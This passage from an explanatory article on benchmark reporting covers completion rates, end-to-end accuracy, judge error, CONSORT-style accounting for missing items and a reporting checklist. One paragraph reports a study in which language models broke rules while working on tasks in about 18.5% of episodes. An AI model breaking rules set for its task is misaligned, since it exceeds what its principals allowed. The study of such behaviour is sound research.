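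0.98c + 0.2(1 − c).

| True completion rate | Completion rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% |
| 50% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 27.8% |
| 3% | 22.3% |

At 90% the two errors almost cancel, so a test at that length alone would make the judge look accurate. At 3% the judge reports more than seven times the true rate. If the error rates are the same at every length, an evaluator can recover c by subtracting 0.2 from the reported rate and dividing the result by 0.78. The error rates may vary with length, which is another reason to test several lengths.

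The same copies show what an overall quality score measures. A score meant to ignore length, such as UCA, should stay about the same as the copies get shorter, and it should be reported with a completion rate. A score meant to include completeness should fall roughly in proportion to the number of items removed. If that score barely drops, the judge is grading only what the model produced, regardless of its prompt.

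## Reporting the result: a table, a worked example and a checklist

When evaluators write up a benchmark, they usually already have all the counts a reader needs to judge a score. Reporting these counts adds only a few rows to the table, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a benchmark sends two models ten requests each, each for a table of 200 rows. Model A returns six rows each time and ends its answer normally. Model B returns nine full tables, and its tenth answer hits the output limit after 100 rows. One of Model B's requests also fails because of a network error, and the evaluators resend it.

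| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows requested (N) | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Rows produced (M) | 60 | 1,900 |
| Rows correct (X) | 59 | 1,710 |
| Per-output accuracy (X/M) | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Completion rate (M/N) | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| End-to-end accuracy (X/N) | 2.95% | 85.5% |
| Complete responses | 0 | 9 |
| Early stops | 10 | 0 |
| Truncated responses | 0 | 1 |
| Refused or unparseable responses | 0 | 0 |
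| Failed requests, sent again | 0 | 1 |

A note under the table should give the rules and settings behind it. Here it could read:

> Each ratio pools the rows from all ten requests. Missing rows count as wrong in end-to-end accuracy and are excluded from per-output accuracy. Both models had an output limit of 32,000 tokens per response, including reasoning, and answered each request once at default settings. A program matched the rows by key.

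An accurate headline for this result would be "Model B got 85.5% of the requested rows right, while Model A returned only 3% of them". The headline "Model A leads on table extraction with 98.3% accuracy, ahead of Model B on 90.0%" would be misleading, even though both figures are true. Model B delivered 29 times as many correct rows as Model A, but it also delivered 190 wrong rows to Model A's one. Those error counts are missing from both headlines.

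Each cause needs its own row because the rate for any one cause can mislead on its own. Model B's truncation rate is 10% and Model A's is zero, so a report that gave only truncation rates would make Model A look more complete.

### Where completion falls

The table covers only one length, so Model A's result doesn't show whether the model fails on all tables or only on long ones. Suppose the evaluators also send ten requests at each of three shorter lengths. The next table gives the numbers of correct, produced and requested rows, in that order.

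| Rows per request | Model A, counts | Model A, end-to-end | Model B, counts | Model B, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49 / 50 / 50 | 98.0% | 46 / 50 / 50 | 92.0% |
| 20 | 59 / 60 / 200 | 29.5% | 183 / 200 / 200 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 58 / 60 / 500 | 11.6% | 455 / 500 / 500 | 91.0% |
| 200 | 59 / 60 / 2,000 | 2.95% | 1,710 / 1,900 / 2,000 | 85.5% |

Model A stops after six rows on every longer request. Its per-output accuracy stays between 96.7% and 98.3%, so breaking down that ratio alone by length would not reveal the problem. Its completion rate falls from 100% to 30%, 12% and 3% as requests get longer. Model B completes every request of up to 50 rows and falls slightly short at 200.

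The breakdown also shows where the ranking changes. Model A is ahead on five-row requests. If Model A always stops at six rows, Model B overtakes it on seven-row requests, where Model A can get about 5.9 of the 7 rows right (84%) and Model B should still get about 92%.

A single figure for all four lengths depends heavily on the averaging rule. Pooling the rows gives Model A an end-to-end accuracy of 8.2%, while averaging the four percentages gives 35.5%. For Model B, the two methods give 87.1% and 90.0%. A report that combines lengths should state which rule it used and include the accuracy at each length.

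### Which number should head a leaderboard

End-to-end accuracy is the best default because it measures how much of the request the user received in usable form. Someone who sends one request and needs the whole table would choose Model B, which a leaderboard sorted by end-to-end accuracy would rank higher.

Someone who can split the work may choose differently. In batches of five, 2,000 rows take 400 requests. At the accuracy each model had on five-row requests, Model A would return about 1,960 correct rows and Model B about 1,840. For this user, per-output accuracy and completion by length are more informative than end-to-end accuracy at 200 rows. Per-output accuracy shows which model makes fewer errors in the rows it returns, and the completion rates show the largest batch each model can reliably complete.

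That estimate calls for caution. Model A's lead at five rows is a difference of three rows out of 50, which could easily be due to chance. The later rows of a long table may also be harder, and 400 requests cost more than ten would if each has to include the source document. If users are expected to work in batches, a benchmark should test batches and report the results as a separate setting, with the same N and the number of requests.

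The effort needed to check the output matters too. If rows have keys, a program can easily list Model A's 1,940 missing rows, but finding Model B's 190 wrong rows could mean comparing all 1,900 with the source. A user who has another way to fill gaps, but no easy way to find errors, has good reason to put per-output accuracy first, as long as the completion rate is reported beside it.

Official guidance also ties the choice to the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators. It gives the example of software that screens job applicants, where a business might prioritise recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision to filter out weak ones.

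A public leaderboard serves both kinds of users, so it should sort by end-to-end accuracy and show the other two ratios in the next columns. It can also include a combined score such as F1, but not in place of the three ratios.

### What current guidance asks for

The main official document in the United States is AI 800-2, a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its three sections cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March, including on important practices missing from it. The International Network still cited it as an initial public draft in July.

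The NIST draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualifying claims, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. Those are sensible recommendations, but a confidence interval would not account for Model A's 1,940 missing rows. If the rows it produced are independent, the 95% interval for its 98.3% accuracy would run from about 91% to 100%.

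The International Network's guidance builds on AI 800-2. It tells evaluators to "clearly document both the metric and the aggregation method used", which covers the averaging rule. It also calls summary statistics "insufficient on their own" and asks evaluators to keep full logs, with the model version, provider and settings. It advises them to read the transcripts of failed runs and sort the failures, including formatting errors and subtle refusals, into categories. But it has no rule on whether those failures stay in the denominator and doesn't ask evaluators to publish how many there were, so a report on Model A could follow all of this advice and still lead with 98.3%.

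Reporting checklists from researchers have a similar gap. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how AI developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Its summary checklist includes the question "Does the report state the number of evaluation items?" For the ten table requests, the answer could be 10 or 2,000, depending on what counts as an item. The checklist also covers the scoring method, the exact model version, performance statistics, uncertainty and the number of runs, but it has no line for missing or excluded responses.

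In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) drew up a reporting format from 52 papers and applied it to 101,843 published results. They found that reports often omit details readers need to interpret a score. EvalEval's website for the project lists output length, reasoning budget, number of attempts and the harness (the software that runs the test) among the settings to disclose. Readers also need M to see that an answer is short, because these settings only help explain why.

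### The older model: clinical trials

Medical researchers faced the same problem with patients who drop out. Suppose 100 people start a drug, 40 stop taking it because of side effects, and 45 of the other 60 recover. The recovery rate is 75% among those who finish, but that figure leaves out the people the drug suited least. If 10 of the 40 also recover, the rate among everyone who started is 55%.

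Clinical trials deal with this through intention-to-treat analysis. According to the tutorial *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, researchers should analyse participants in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received, and measure the outcome for everyone assigned. The benchmark equivalent is to keep every requested item in the denominator, whatever the model did with the request.

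Researchers who follow CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, must show how close they came to this. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the latest version, which has 30 items. Five of them have direct equivalents in reporting a model's accuracy.

| CONSORT 2025 | Equivalent in a benchmark report |
|---|---|
| "Definition of who is included in each analysis" | Which responses and items each denominator includes |
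| "How missing data were handled in the analysis" | Whether missing items count as wrong or drop out |
| Numbers assigned, treated and analysed, by group | Requests sent, responses received and responses scored, by model |
| "losses and exclusions after randomisation, together with reasons" | Truncated, refused, failed and excluded responses, with causes |
| Numbers analysed and numbers with data, for each outcome | N and M beside each score |

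The recommended format for results, which gives the counts beside the percentage, is also worth copying. In an example from *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, 46/150 (31%) of patients with usual care had moderate to severe pain after six weeks, compared with 28/153 (18%) of those who did exercises. At six months the denominators had fallen to 133 and 145, so a reader can see that some patients' data were missing. In the same format, Model A's scores would be 59/60 (98.3%) and 59/2,000 (2.95%), which are hard to confuse.

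Reporting a result as a fraction is safer than relying on a label. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for trial protocols, warns that many analyses described as intention-to-treat handle missing outcomes in different ways. The CONSORT guide advises researchers to avoid terms such as "modified intention-to-treat" and instead define who is in each analysis. "Accuracy" is similarly ambiguous in benchmark tables, because the word doesn't show how missing outputs were counted.

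The parallel with clinical trials has limits, because a patient who leaves a trial may still recover, and researchers who count that patient as a failure are guessing at an outcome they didn't observe. Counting a row that Model A never wrote as wrong in end-to-end accuracy involves no guess, since the row is missing from the user's table.

CONSORT's flow diagram also counts people, and a benchmark that counted only responses would record all ten of Model A's responses as received and scored. A separate CONSORT item, new in 2025, is closer to a completion rate because it covers how much of the treatment people received. In one of its examples, 138 of 174 people assigned an exercise programme completed it and 29 completed part of it. Benchmarks with long answers need to count both responses and the items within them.

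CONSORT governs reporting and doesn't prescribe an analysis, although its guide describes intention-to-treat as widely recommended. Disclosure rules still seem to help. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT had more complete reporting on 25 of 27 checklist items, though the review can't prove that endorsement was the cause.

### Benchmarks that account for what is missing

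Some AI researchers already publish this kind of accounting. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, explains why 38 of its 7,952 results are missing. Twenty-eight came from an item with an out-of-date clause, six were replies that the scorer couldn't parse, three were timeouts, and one was a request that the provider rejected. It excludes all 38 but also reports the scores with parse failures counted as wrong. In the blind condition, this lowers Claude Fable 5's score by 1.2 points, to 81.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.6 points, to 73.7%.

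The same check can change a ranking. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026), a test on a traditional Chinese system of fortune-telling, counts invalid answers as wrong, and its top three models are Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max. Excluding invalid answers moves Qwen3.8-Max from third to first.

Excluding refusals can raise the rates of both good and bad results. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) studied whether models break rules while working on a task. Of 7,950 episodes, 5,679 (71.4%) were faithful completions, 1,469 (18.5%) broke the rules, and 794 were refusals. The study kept refusals in the denominator. Without them, the first two shares would rise to 79.4% and 20.5%, so the models would look both more reliable and more prone to breaking rules.

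The study also had two rules for unfinished work. It excluded 25 episodes in which GLM-5.3 reached a call limit, but kept six unfinished episodes from DeepSeek models. The researchers had set the rules at different times, so they applied each one to all the models and found that the three main comparisons held either way. This check takes little effort, and researchers who change a benchmark's rules partway through should run it.

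Counts should come from the outputs themselves. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) found 297 usable files out of 300 planned reports. An earlier count was 299 because two empty files had the status "ok" in the log.

A benchmark that reports several measures may need more than one exclusion count. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) has separate columns for failed calls, empty answers and invalid answers, all of which it excludes. It also counts answers without a usable confidence rating, which it keeps for accuracy but leaves out when it tests how well confidence predicts accuracy. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative, and therefore unusable, confidence rating on 55% of items, so its accuracy and confidence results have very different denominators.

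Readers can check exclusions more easily if they can see each one. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) analysed 1,807 of 2,055 combinations of model pair and task, and released a table with a reason for each of the 248 it left out. Committing to such a table in advance is better still. The plan for *norregel* (2026), a benchmark on Norwegian law, required the researchers to report every run and every group of excluded items, which makes it harder to omit an inconvenient one later.

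### A checklist for the report

1. Define the item, and state where N comes from. Give N for each request and in total.
2. Print N, M and X for every model, and count duplicates and unrequested items separately.
3. Give all three ratios, with the denominator in the column heading. "Correct / requested" is clearer than "accuracy".
4. For each model, count the responses that were complete, stopped early, truncated, refused, unparseable or lost to a failure. Assign one main cause to each response, so that the counts add up to the number of requests.
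5. List every exclusion and rerun with its reason, and state whether the rule predates the results.
6. State how each score treats missing items. Recalculate it under the other treatment, or give bounds, and report whether the ranking changes.
7. Name the averaging rule, and state what an empty response scores.
8. Give the exact model version, provider, dates, prompt, sampling settings, number of runs and retry policy. Give the output limit too, and state whether reasoning counts towards it.
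9. Break the counts down by requested length, using at least one length that every model can finish.
10. If a judge model graded the answers, publish its prompt and its error rates on deliberately shortened copies.
11. Release the counts and finish reason for each response, so that readers can calculate any other score.

An abstract or leaderboard rarely has room for all this, but it can include the three counts. A reader can work out every ratio for Model B from "1,710 of 2,000 rows correct (1,900 returned)".
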